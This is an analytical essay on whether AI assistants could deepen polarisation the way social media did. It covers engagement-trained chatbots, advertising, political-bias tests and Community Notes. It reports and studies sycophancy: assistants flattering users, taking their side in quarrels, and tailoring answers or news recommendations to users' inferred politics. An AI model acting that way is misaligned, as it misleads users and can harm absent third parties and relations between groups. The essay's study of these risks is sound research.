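Engagement ranking seems to have favoured hostility on at least one platform. An audit by Milli and colleagues (2024), quoted in Asia Times, found that Twitter's ranking amplified emotionally charged posts hostile to outgroups, compared with a chronological feed. Piccardi and colleagues found that seeing more hostile posts made people colder towards the other political party.

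An assistant writes a new answer for one reader instead of choosing among other people's posts, and agreement will usually please that reader more than a stranger's insult would. Experiments have found that people prefer flattering bots and that these bots can make opinions more extreme. Training on people's ratings of answers is enough to reward flattery, even if no one measures engagement.

Some companies train chatbots directly for engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta improved the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Annotators picked the more engaging of two replies, and Meta trained a model to predict their choices. Other models predicted whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up. Meta used these predictions to train new versions of the characters, then tested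 each version on randomly chosen users for a week. Seven of the eight versions tested this way increased engagement, and one of them raised a measure of engagement depth by 19.4 per cent.

A character can also hold people's attention by being funny, so more engagement need not mean more flattery. Nie and colleagues distinguish these characters from assistants, which people expect to be knowledgeable and truthful. But the method would also work on an assistant if a company chose to use it.

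### Choosing sources that fit one's views

Broadband probably made partisans more hostile to the other party by giving them more partisan media to choose from. Assistants could have the same effect only if people chose one that favors their politics, or if the assistant chose sources that match their views.

So far, few people seem to choose a chatbot for its politics, and several of the main ones have similar politics. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) reports that 44 per cent of American adults surveyed in February 2026 said they used ChatGPT, 24 per cent Gemini and 8 per cent Grok. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) studied six chatbots before the Swedish election and found that Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral took relatively similar positions. GPT differed mainly by being more neutral, and Grok differed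 on several questions about migration, crime and gender.

That could change. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable*, which tested two openly political chatbots alongside five mainstream ones, warns that the market could split along ideological lines. But people may misjudge the politics of the chatbots they choose. According to Free Systems' *AI’s Political Architecture*, Americans who rated models' answers to contentious questions in 2025 judged Elon Musk's Grok the most left-wing.

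People can also be selective about which answers they trust. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found that a model persuades people less when they think it is politically biased. So if an assistant gives a conservative and a liberal the same correction, it might convince only one of them.

The other route already exists in a simple form. Grok recommended mostly right-wing news outlets to simulated conservatives and mostly left-wing ones to simulated liberals. Nobody has shown that real users follow such recommendations or become more hostile as a result.

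### Existing hostility and missing context

The Russian network VK increased hate crime only where nationalism was already strong. Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest that a platform's effect might resemble that of "a match on dry tinder", which is hard to identify once the fire is burning. An assistant's effect could depend even more directly on existing hostility, because most of its information about a situation comes from the user. For example, a user who asks why a minority "refuses to integrate" is already making an accusation.

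Assistants could plausibly do more harm in places with serious ethnic conflict, such as Bosnia. But nearly all the experiments with bots recruited Americans, and most concerned party politics, so their average results may be a poor guide to the effects there.

Translation also works differently in a private chat than on X. Someone who pastes a note from a Turkish neighbour into an assistant has chosen the text, knows a machine is translating it and can ask what it means. But she will ask only if she suspects something is missing. If the translation sounds curt, she may conclude that her neighbour is rude.

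### Performing and gathering a crowd

People on social media can win likes from an audience by insulting opponents. A private chat has no such audience, so users have little incentive to do this. VK may also have helped users organise group attacks by introducing them to each other, which assistants don't normally do.

If most of an assistant's influence stays inside the chat, trials on scattered individuals capture a larger share of that influence than of a social network's. They would still miss the effects on people the user talks to afterwards.

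The difference disappears when an assistant replies in public. *@GrokSet* (2026) reproduces an exchange in which someone on X asked Grok to choose among three Nigerian politicians, and it gave Peter Obi "a narrow edge". Another user then wrote that anyone who couldn't appreciate this was an enemy of the nation and should be treated as one. Such exchanges may be unusual, because Grok's posts got fewer replies than people's posts did, though about as many likes.

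Assistants also write posts that users publish as their own. Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, used detection software to score 995,629 LinkedIn posts from 0 to 1 for signs of AI writing. Posts that scored 0.1 higher than the same author's other posts got 1.5 per cent more engagement and were more likely to ask readers to comment, share or follow. They were also longer, and most of the extra engagement was associated with their length, so better writing by AI may not explain it.

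People who used AI most wrote about politics in 1.6 per cent of their posts, compared with 5.9 per cent for those who used it least. The study is evidence that assistants help people compete for attention, but with so few political posts, it is not evidence that they make political arguments nastier. An organiser could still use an assistant to write a hundred angry posts in an afternoon.

### The same answers for millions

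OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) says ChatGPT reaches 1.2 billion people a week. The nearest precedent is American television. Vox's *AI could reverse social media's worst consequence* (2026) reports that on a typical evening in the 1960s, about 90 per cent of viewers watched the news on one of three networks. Vox says this led to broad agreement on basic facts but also helped the government wage a war "in the name of lies".

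The Financial Times analysis of chatbots, as quoted in Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media*, made a similar comparison. It classes the printing press and TikTok as media that amplify radical voices, and radio, television and chatbots as media that favour elites and experts. But Rwanda's RTLM was a radio station too, so control by a few people makes a medium moderate only if those people are moderate.

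Shared answers also change the pattern of mistakes. Suppose 1,000 people each consult a different source, and every source is wrong about one question in ten. On each question, about 100 people will be misinformed, and the other 900 can correct them. If all 1,000 use one system that is wrong equally often, they will make the same number of mistakes in total, but on one question in ten everybody will be wrong. Issue polarization can be low even when people share a mistake, such as believing a false accusation against a minority.

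### Private tailoring

One system can also give different people different answers, and Timoneda warns researchers not to assume that everyone gets the same message. Grok adjusted its answers on gun control even for users who had revealed their politics but no view on guns.

*Prioritize Economy or Climate Action* (2025) tested ChatGPT's memory and its custom instructions, a setting where users can describe themselves. The researchers entered statements typical of Republican or Democratic voters, then asked eight questions on unrelated topics. ChatGPT adapted its answers to the political views it had inferred, and in one case recommended going to church.

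Such advice could contribute to the sorting that Törnberg describes, in which tastes and habits line up with party. If assistants recommend church to conservatives and health-food restaurants to progressives, the two groups will have fewer places to meet, even when no answer is hostile. This is speculative, because the audits used invented users and did not measure what anyone did with the advice.

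Tailoring in a private chat is also hard to notice. Anna can buy the newspaper Ben reads and complain about its slant, but she can't see what his assistant tells him about her political party.

### Replacing people or preparing to meet them

Talking to an assistant can replace a conversation with someone from an outgroup or prepare a person for one. In one experiment, talking to a bot representing the other party made people slightly more willing to have a real conversation with a political opponent. In another, two weeks without AI led people to see others in person more often, though nobody measured whether the people they saw belonged to an outgroup.

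Which effect matters more depends on what the person would have done otherwise. Someone who never speaks to opponents loses no contact by practising with a bot, and might gain the confidence to talk to them. Someone who used to ask a Muslim colleague about Ramadan and now asks ChatGPT may get a better answer but lose a friendly conversation.

| Mechanism | What made it work before | Do assistants share this? | Case for transfer |
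|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarding engagement or approval | Hostile posts drew reactions | In changed form, since flattery wins approval | Shown for flattery, with mixed evidence of harm |
| Choosing congenial sources | Many partisan outlets | Partly, through recommendations and selective trust | Plausible |
| Dependence on prior hostility | An audience ready to respond | Yes, and users also supply the account of events | Plausible |
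| Translation without context | Foreign posts shown to strangers | Partly, but users can ask for an explanation | Plausible, probably milder |
| Performing for an audience | Likes and followers | Only in public replies and posts written with AI | Doubtful for private chats |
| Mobs and coordination | Contact between attackers | Rarely | Doubtful |
| Similar answers for very many people | A few television networks | Yes, on many factual questions | Similarity shown, effect on groups unknown |
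| Private tailoring | Personalised feeds, to a lesser degree | Yes | Shown with simulated users, effect on real users unknown |
| Replacing contact | Time spent on a medium instead of with people | Yes | Plausible |
| Rehearsing contact | Little precedent | Yes, with suitable instructions | Shown, but small and short-term |

### Two neighbours and their assistants

Suppose Ben keeps parking across Anna's drive, and she has left an angry note on his windscreen. Anna doesn't know that he parks there to unload his mother's wheelchair, and Ben doesn't know that his car has made her late for work twice. Each puts 70 per cent of the blame on the other, which adds up to 140. If they agreed about who was at fault, the total would be 100, so the extra 40 points are a rough measure of how much they disagree.

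First, each consults a sycophantic assistant. Anna's assistant tells her that she has been very patient and drafts a message threatening to have the car towed. Ben's tells him that a man caring for his mother deserves better than that note, and drafts an indignant reply. Each now puts 85 per cent of the blame on the other, for a total of 170 per cent. When the messages arrive, Anna and Ben each see more proof that the other is unreasonable. Each assistant had heard only one side of the story and had no way of learning the other.

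Now suppose each consults an assistant that sets out the other's view. Anna's has no information about the wheelchair either, but it can say that Ben may have a reason she hasn't seen, and suggest asking him. Ben's can point out that a blocked drive might make someone late for work. Each now puts 60 per cent of the blame on the other, and the total falls to 120. Anna knocks on Ben's door, hears about the wheelchair, and they agree that he can stop there for ten minutes if he warns her first. The assistants made it more likely that Anna and Ben would talk, and talking settled the quarrel.

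If only Anna has the better assistant, the total is 60 + 85, or 145, slightly worse than at the start. She might apologise for the note, and Ben might take the apology as an admission that he was right.

If Ben is parking there out of spite, even the better assistant could talk Anna out of a fair complaint by repeatedly suggesting kind reasons for his behavior. It should describe his possible view as a guess.

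The first half of the example may exaggerate the harm, because Ibrahim and colleagues found that a flattering bot did not increase blame compared with a neutral one. Even if the example ends well, Anna might not change her mind about Ben's party.

Anna and Ben might both rate the flattering assistant higher. The company would then see two satisfied customers and no sign that their quarrel was getting worse.

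### Is the comparison with social media fair?

The philosopher Dan Williams makes the best published case that assistants are unlike social media, in an essay summarised by Hvylya's *Philosopher explained how LLMs could undo the damage of a decade*. He argues that likes and reposts led political commentators to perform for their audiences and say what those audiences wanted to hear. Assistants, he says, are polite and can go through the evidence with one person and answer that person's doubts, which no mass medium could do. He also says that companies build assistants to be accurate and useful, whereas social media companies built feeds for engagement. Williams calls his thesis "highly speculative" and bases it largely on his own experience with assistants.

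He is right that there is no audience, at least in private chats. His point about incentives holds mainly where customers can notice mistakes. A programmer soon finds out when code doesn't run, and will pay for an assistant that writes better code. Anna has no similar way to check whether an assistant has been fair to Ben.

Brady and Finkel give the best argument for the opposite view. To the objection that chatbots are not networks, they reply that the business model matters more than the technology. When advertisers pay for a free product, the company earns money by holding people's attention, as broadcast television did.

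Their television example also weakens their argument. As Vox points out, the old networks wanted the broadest possible audience, which discouraged them from airing unusual views. Whether advertising rewards division therefore depends on whether a product has to suit everyone at once or can suit each person separately. Assistants can suit each person separately, so in that respect they are closer to a Facebook feed than to the evening news of 1965.

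### Advertising in assistants

In 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called advertising a last resort (Olson, *ChatGPT Is Starting to Look a Lot Like Facebook*, 2026). OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that by 31 August 2026, ChatGPT's advertisements were earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year. That is less than a dollar a year for each of its more than one billion weekly users, though not all of them see advertisements.

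EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how ChatGPT's advertising system worked in October, when it covered 89 countries. Software searches for advertisements that match the conversation, a language model selects candidates, and an auction determines the placement and price. The winning advertisement appears below the answer, which a separate system writes. OpenAI's separation of the two is a choice, since researchers are already working out how to put advertisements inside answers, for example in *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026).

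OpenAI's competitors have made different choices:

- Google shows advertisements in its AI search summaries. It is also hiring an engineering director to bring them to the Gemini app, where it plans to match them to several messages in a chat, according to Horne (2026), in *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context*. The app has more than a billion monthly users.
- Microsoft has advertising formats made for Copilot, and Meta uses people's interactions with its AI to personalise advertising, as *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) notes.
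- Anthropic says that Claude will remain free of advertisements and that advertisers will not influence its answers, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026).

Keeping advertisements out of the answers addresses the fear that a hotel chain could buy a recommendation, but not Brady and Finkel's concern about later design decisions. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI over the advertisements, expects the first ones to follow the company's principles. She doubts that later ones will, because OpenAI is building "an economic engine that creates strong incentives to override its own rules" (quoted in The Decoder, *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer*).

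But advertising may reward long, flattering chats in an assistant less than it rewards scrolling in a feed. An advertisement below a question about hotels is presumably worth more than one below an hour of complaints about Ben. OpenAI tells advertisers that people come to ChatGPT with clear goals, such as planning a renovation.

Subscriptions probably matter more than advertising for now. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* puts ChatGPT's consumer subscribers at over 50 million. If they paid an average of $10 a month, they would bring in $6 billion a year, six times the August rate for advertising. Subscription revenue offers some protection against advertisers' influence, but not against flattery, because a customer who enjoys being agreed with may also renew. Hitzig says OpenAI was already making ChatGPT more flattering, despite internal warnings.

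Features that improve discussion can also hurt a company by reducing engagement or trust in AI. *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement* (Heseltine, Bail and colleagues, 2026) found both effects in simulated social media. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, bots that defied people's expectations about the bots' party reduced affective polarization, but people trusted AI less after talking to these bots than after talking to an ally who agreed with them.

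Like social media, assistants therefore seem likely to pursue approval, whether or not they carry advertising, but they seem less likely to reproduce its public outrage. Brady and Finkel's more specific forecast would gain support if the free, advertising-funded version of an assistant flattered people more than the paid version of the same model.

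## Design and oversight choices the evidence supports

Nobody appears to have tested whether redesigning a popular assistant improves relations between groups, so the evidence for each design choice comes from shorter experiments and from experience with earlier technologies. The table ranks seven choices by how well that evidence supports them.

| Rank | Design choice | Main finding behind it | Strength of support |
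|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Train and test against sycophancy | Endorsement made people less willing to repair a quarrel, and flattering bots made political opinions more extreme | Several large randomised experiments, though one found no more blame than with a neutral bot |
| 2 | Don't use approval or time spent as the only target | People preferred flattering bots, and liked some of the helpful ones less | Fairly consistent experiments, little evidence from products |
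| 3 | Present the absent party's view | A bot that listened while arguing the other side made people warmer towards opponents | Several experiments, mostly with short-lived effects |
| 4 | Encourage contact with people | Cooperating online reduced prejudice, and people met others more often during two weeks without AI | Moderate for contact, weak for an assistant's suggestion |
| 5 | Measure even-handedness | Assistants adapted some answers to simulated users' politics | Good evidence of the problem, none that better scores improve relations |
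| 6 | Label translations, show the original and flag doubts | People blamed a partner less when they thought software was translating | One experiment with 32 pairs, plus reported incidents |
| 7 | Reward approval from both sides | Raters on X split less neatly into two camps after X adopted this rule | Observational, with no measure of how people felt |

### Flattery and the absent party

A company can test an assistant for sycophancy by describing the same quarrel to it twice, changing only who is asking. Suppose the assistant puts 80 per cent of the blame on Ben when Anna asks, and 75 per cent on Anna when Ben asks. These figures add up to 155, but they would add up to 100 if the assistant judged only the facts. A total well below 100 would show that the assistant tends to blame whoever asks.

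Changing the training is harder. Usually, people rate answers to one person's request, so Ben never rates what Anna's assistant wrote about him. A company could tell raters to imagine they are the absent person reading the answer, or ask users a month later whether the advice had helped. Later ratings would at least correct for first impressions, since in Kirk and colleagues' trial the appeal of warm chatbots faded over four weeks.

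Cheng, Farzmahdi and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving social media for democratic discourse* that some social media companies now weigh users' well-being as well as engagement. They doubt that such changes will last if they reduce advertising too much. The reduction may be small, though, since the feeds that Stray and colleagues tested hardly changed how long people spent on the platforms.

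In a personal quarrel, an assistant should usually mention what the other person might be thinking and label it as a guess, though a woman whose husband hits her doesn't need to have his point of view explained. On a political question, the assistant can report what the other side's supporters tell pollsters. It should also avoid a blunt tone, because Hruschka and Appel's blunt bot made people colder towards those who disagreed with them.

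Cheng, Farzmahdi and colleagues propose a "devil's advocate button" for social media, which would show a user good arguments against a post. An assistant could easily offer one. The button leaves the choice to the user, but people who avoid their opponents will probably avoid it too.

An assistant could also suggest that Anna talk to Ben. The evidence that contact helps is much better than the evidence that people would follow such a suggestion, and even practising with a bot made people only slightly more willing to talk to a real opponent. Still, the suggestion has no downside for the user. It may lead people to use the company's product less, which is another reason not to judge an assistant by how much time people spend with it.

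### Translations that readers can check

Researchers have tested only one part of the advice on translation, the label, in Gao and colleagues' experiment. A link to the original would let bilingual readers catch errors like the wrong prime minister in the Japanese trade minister's post, but it would do little for readers who know no Japanese. They need the software to mark the words it had to infer, such as a subject missing from the original.

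Cheng, Farzmahdi and colleagues suggest showing users the software's confidence level and letting them correct it. Readers would soon ignore warnings if every post had one, so platforms should probably reserve them for serious doubts. Platforms should also let people turn off automatic translation, though many will keep the default setting.

### How laboratories measure even-handedness

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The requests in each pair approach a topic from opposite political sides, for example by asking for an essay in favour of each party's health policy. Another model judges whether the two answers match in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. In 2025, the scores were 97 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 95 for Claude Opus 4.1, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for GPT-5 and 66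 for Llama 4. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached 98.3 per cent by September 2026, up from 94.9 for Mythos 5. The test can do little to distinguish between models that score this close to the maximum.

An assistant can also get full marks for balance by flattering both sides equally. If it writes one user a glowing essay for a petrol tax and another user an equally glowing one against it, the pair is balanced, but neither user has read the other side's case. Anthropic separately measures whether a model acknowledges opposing views, and Opus 4.1 scored only 46 per cent and Sonnet 4.5 35 per cent. A low score isn't always a fault, because someone who asks for a persuasive essay may not want objections in it.

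Each test conversation is one request and one answer, so the test doesn't measure how an assistant behaves once it has learned a user's politics. Grok 4 scored 96 per cent, but in Timoneda's longer conversations its successor, Grok 4.3, agreed less with climate science when talking to sceptics.

A Claude model also grades the answers. As a check, Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a sample, and the two models agreed 92 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent among human graders in a similar exercise. But models may agree because they share a slant, and they also make mistakes. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked.

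The test in OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) comes closer to measuring sycophancy. It uses about 500 questions on 100 topics, with wording that ranges from charged liberal to charged conservative. GPT-5 grades the answers for five faults, including "user escalation", or amplifying the user's stance. Neutral questions produced little bias and emotional ones produced a moderate amount. Charged liberal questions had the most influence.

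OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT's responses show signs of political bias. Most responses have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political responses would be higher. If one response in 200 were political, 0.01 per cent of all responses would be 2 per cent of the political ones. The test also leaves out answers that use web search, where one-sided recommendations of news outlets would appear. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), updated in October, refers to the test but gives no new scores.

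Both companies concentrated on American politics, and outside researchers have found that results can change with the test conditions. Chatterjee (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave eight models a political questionnaire in 300 ways and 14 languages. The language, instructions and answer format all strongly influenced a model's apparent political position. *Clash of Languages* (2026), which used Anthropic's grading criteria, also found that neutrality depends on the language of the request.

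*Poli-Bias* (2026) tested models on pairs of legally equivalent conflicts that differed only in the countries involved. Two versions of the Chinese model Qwen rejected the premise for one country but not the other in 22 and 14 per cent of pairs, compared with at most 2.8 per cent for the other models. An assistant that treats Democrats and Republicans alike may therefore still favour one side in an international conflict, such as Bosnia's.

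A better test would use longer conversations and ask real supporters of each side whether the assistant had described their views fairly. Anthropic already says Claude should be able to describe each side's views in terms that side would recognise, and this test would measure that ability.

### Rewarding approval from both sides

Bridging-based ranking favours posts that appeal to people who usually disagree, rather than those with the most approval overall. X uses it in Community Notes, where volunteers write short corrections to misleading posts and rate one another's notes. In February 2022, X dropped a simpler rule that published a note if at least 84 per cent of raters found it helpful (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026, *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*).

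The new rule uses a model that predicts each rating, which Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, set out in full. In words, it is:

predicted rating = average rating + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's position × note's position)

A rating is 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful. The software infers raters' positions from past ratings, placing people who judge notes alike close together. It then separates out approval that comes from sharing a side, and X shows a note only if the remaining helpfulness score is at least 0.40.

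Suppose the average rating is 0.4, all raters are equally generous, 90 raters stand on the left at −1 and 10 on the right at +1. Everyone on the left finds note A helpful and everyone on the right does not. It has 90 per cent approval, so it would have passed the old rule. The model explains the ratings by giving the note a position of −0.5 and a helpfulness of only 0.1, so X doesn't show it. Note B has 85 per cent approval on both sides. Its position is 0 and its helpfulness is 0.45, so it appears, although fewer people liked it. (The real software also pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero.)

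Bertani and colleagues compared 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors from before and after the change. Raters disagreed more often afterwards, but less along party lines. The share of negative interactions rose from 32 to 39 per cent, while a score for how neatly raters split into two camps fell from 0.74 to 0.65. The researchers suggest that newcomers rate many notes as unhelpful because they must earn the right to write notes, and spotting a flaw takes less work than checking a source. Independent evaluators gave the later notes higher marks, but with only 160 notes the difference could be due to chance.

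The study has no comparison group, and Community Notes was growing at the time. The results were similar among contributors who took part in both periods, so a change in membership is a less likely explanation. But the researchers measured how people rated notes and did not measure how they felt about each other.

Only about 13 per cent of posts for which someone writes a note ever show one to readers, on average 26 hours after the post. Half of all reposts happen within about six hours. If the number still to come keeps halving at that rate, 95 per cent of reposts have happened by the time a typical note appears.

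Researchers disagree about how much the notes achieve. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) found that a note reduced further reposting of right-leaning posts by 55 per cent and of left-leaning posts by 42 per cent. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) describes one study that found a 61 per cent reduction in spread and a later one, by the same researchers, that found no effect on engagement. Notes may also increase hostility, since *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025) reports that people reply more angrily to a misleading post once it carries a note.

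Requiring agreement also keeps accurate notes off the site. In a report that *Community Notes* (2025) cites, 74 per cent of accurate notes about election misinformation never got enough support to appear. Andreou and Sirivianos analysed 213 million ratings and found that raters were split by a second divide besides left and right, one they interpret as trust in institutions. Among heavily rated notes on which left and right hardly differed, X published 71.5 per cent of those that caused little disagreement across the second divide, but only 11.7 per cent of those that caused the most. The current rule cannot detect agreement between people who trust institutions and people who don't.

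An assistant's developer could apply the same principle by rewarding answers that both liberals and conservatives rate highly. That would discourage answers that flatter one side. However, both groups might approve of an answer that is unfair to a minority that belongs to neither. Direct evidence from feeds is also limited, because the one design of this kind that Stray and colleagues tested had no statistically significant effect by itself.

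### How large a trial has to be

The most useful oversight would be a launch with a randomly chosen comparison group. If the launch were large enough, it could measure how an assistant affects people's feelings.

Researchers usually want a trial to have 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of a given size, while accepting a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. With *n* people in each of two groups, the difference between their averages has a standard error of √(2 ÷ *n*) SD. A result counts as significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For 80 per cent of trials to get that far, the true effect must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in all. Rearranging gives:

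people in each group = 2 × 2.80² ÷ (effect in SD)² = 15.7 ÷ (effect in SD)²

Detecting an effect of 0.2 SD requires about 390 people in each group. The number required quadruples each time the effect halves, so detecting an effect of 0.05 SD requires about 6,300 in each group.

Small trials cannot rule out small effects that matter across a population. On a feeling thermometer with an SD of 20, an effect of 0.05 SD is one point, which is more than a year's decline in Americans' ratings of the other party (about 0.6 points). A trial with 300 people in each group has a margin of error of ±0.16 SD, or about 3 points, so even if it found no difference, assistants could still be having an effect equal to about five years of that decline.

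Asking participants the same questions before the trial reduces the number of people needed. If their earlier and later answers have a correlation of 0.8, researchers need only 36 per cent as many people, or about 2,300 in each group instead of 6,300. Randomising whole towns, so that friends get the same product, increases the number needed. With 500 participants in each town and just 1 per cent of the variation lying between towns, the trial needs six times as many people, or about 75 towns in each group.

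Most universities could not run a study this large, but a company with a billion users easily could. Meta already tests its AI characters on randomly chosen users to measure engagement, and it could also ask those users a few questions about other people. A company could launch a new feature, such as a memory for users' opinions, in half of the chosen towns and in the rest six months later.

If a company studies a new assistant feature by launching it to some groups before others, the order has to be random. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that researchers used Facebook's spread from college to college to study mental health, but that a launch in a non-random order can give misleading results. Even a random launch has limits, because people without the new feature may use a competitor's, and it is too late to withhold assistants altogether.

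### Who can check

Audits with simulated users come second because they have already found problems and don't need a company's permission. They are cheap enough to repeat with every new version, which matters because Grok's answers on abortion changed within months. Becker (2025), in *Algorithms Shift Polarization. Why Does Policy Still Miss the Real Problem?*, argues that governments could require independent audits of ranking systems without dictating what those systems show. The same could apply to assistants. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) says the company is working with three outside organisations on a review of Claude's behaviour, including in political conversations. This is better than no review, but the company can stop inviting reviewers.

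Researchers need real conversations to learn whether people resemble the simulated users, and the European Union's Digital Services Act may help them obtain these. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) explains that under Article 40, vetted researchers can request non-public data from very large platforms and search engines to study risks to society. On 31 August 2026, the EU classed ChatGPT as a very large search engine, a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT must comply with the category's extra duties by January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

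It is not clear whether those duties cover ordinary chats. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that ChatGPT often answers without searching the web, and that the EU classed Snapchat as a large platform for its social network, not its private messages. They think the chat function could still count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, had argued that ChatGPT is partly a platform too, because it stores what users enter and the custom versions they make. A researcher may be able to request data on how ChatGPT chose its sources when Anna asks for news about the petrol tax, but the law may not cover its answer when she asks whether Ben is selfish.

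Experience with social media suggests that access will be slow. Researchers have had a right to platforms' public data since 2023, but companies are delaying or refusing requests, according to *Puppets or partners?* (2026). The procedure for non-public data opened only in October 2025, and researchers must justify what they ask for without knowing exactly what a company holds. Public data will be of little use for studying assistants because almost all chats are private. Chats also contain details about people like Ben, who never agreed to take part, so it would be safer for researchers to run their analysis on the company's computers and take away only the totals.

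The rules on companion chatbots have the least to do with understanding between people. In 2025, New York and California passed laws that require companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind some or all users that they are talking to a machine. The procedure is sensible for reasons unrelated to polarization. The reminders probably won't protect users' relationships, because flattery swayed people just as much when they knew the replies came from AI.

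### Should assistants try to reduce polarization at all?

Some people would reject the whole aim of reducing hostility. Anna asked about a tax and didn't agree to let anyone improve her opinion of Ben's party. Hostility can also reflect a real conflict. Campaigners for women's suffrage made many people angry, and an assistant that aimed to keep everyone on good terms might have advised them to wait. A few companies would also be deciding how a billion people should feel about each other, and a company that knows how to make people like a party could use that knowledge to turn them against it.

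Some of the experiments strengthen this objection. Kim and colleagues' most successful bot may have given people a false idea of how close the parties are, and Walter's bot steered people towards a particular policy on Ukraine. A company that rewarded an assistant for warmth or moderation could end up rewarding comforting falsehoods.

The best reply is that informing people about others' views is different from moving people towards those views. An assistant informs Anna if it tells her accurately why drivers like Ben oppose the tax, but if it picks arguments to change her mind or her feelings, it is moving her. Researchers can measure the difference, because information has worked if Anna can estimate more accurately what Ben's party thinks, even if she then likes the party less.

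Both companies say they favour informing. OpenAI says that ChatGPT should not hide relevant viewpoints to nudge users. In one of the traits used to train Claude, its role was "to inform, not to guide", and it wasn't Claude's place to push people to challenge their perspectives. An assistant that read this too strictly might not tell Anna why Ben could have parked there, even though offering her a possible reason leaves the judgement to her.

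Leaving assistants as they are would not be neutral either. Training them on approval already influences people, and GPT-4o's standard history summaries shifted readers' opinions even though no one had asked for a slant. A few companies hold most of this influence whether or not they try to reduce polarization.

Even with this distinction, someone still has to choose which views to include and how much space to give them. Community Notes has the same problem. Andreou and Sirivianos cite the criticism that its rule pressures raters in the minority to side with the majority. Publishing the criteria for choosing views and letting outsiders test them would limit a company's power over the choice, but not eliminate it.

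On balance, the objection holds against making warmth or agreement a hidden goal, but not against telling people what the other side thinks. It is also much weaker when people ask for help. If Anna and Ben both want an assistant to help settle their quarrel, it can openly try to reconcile them.
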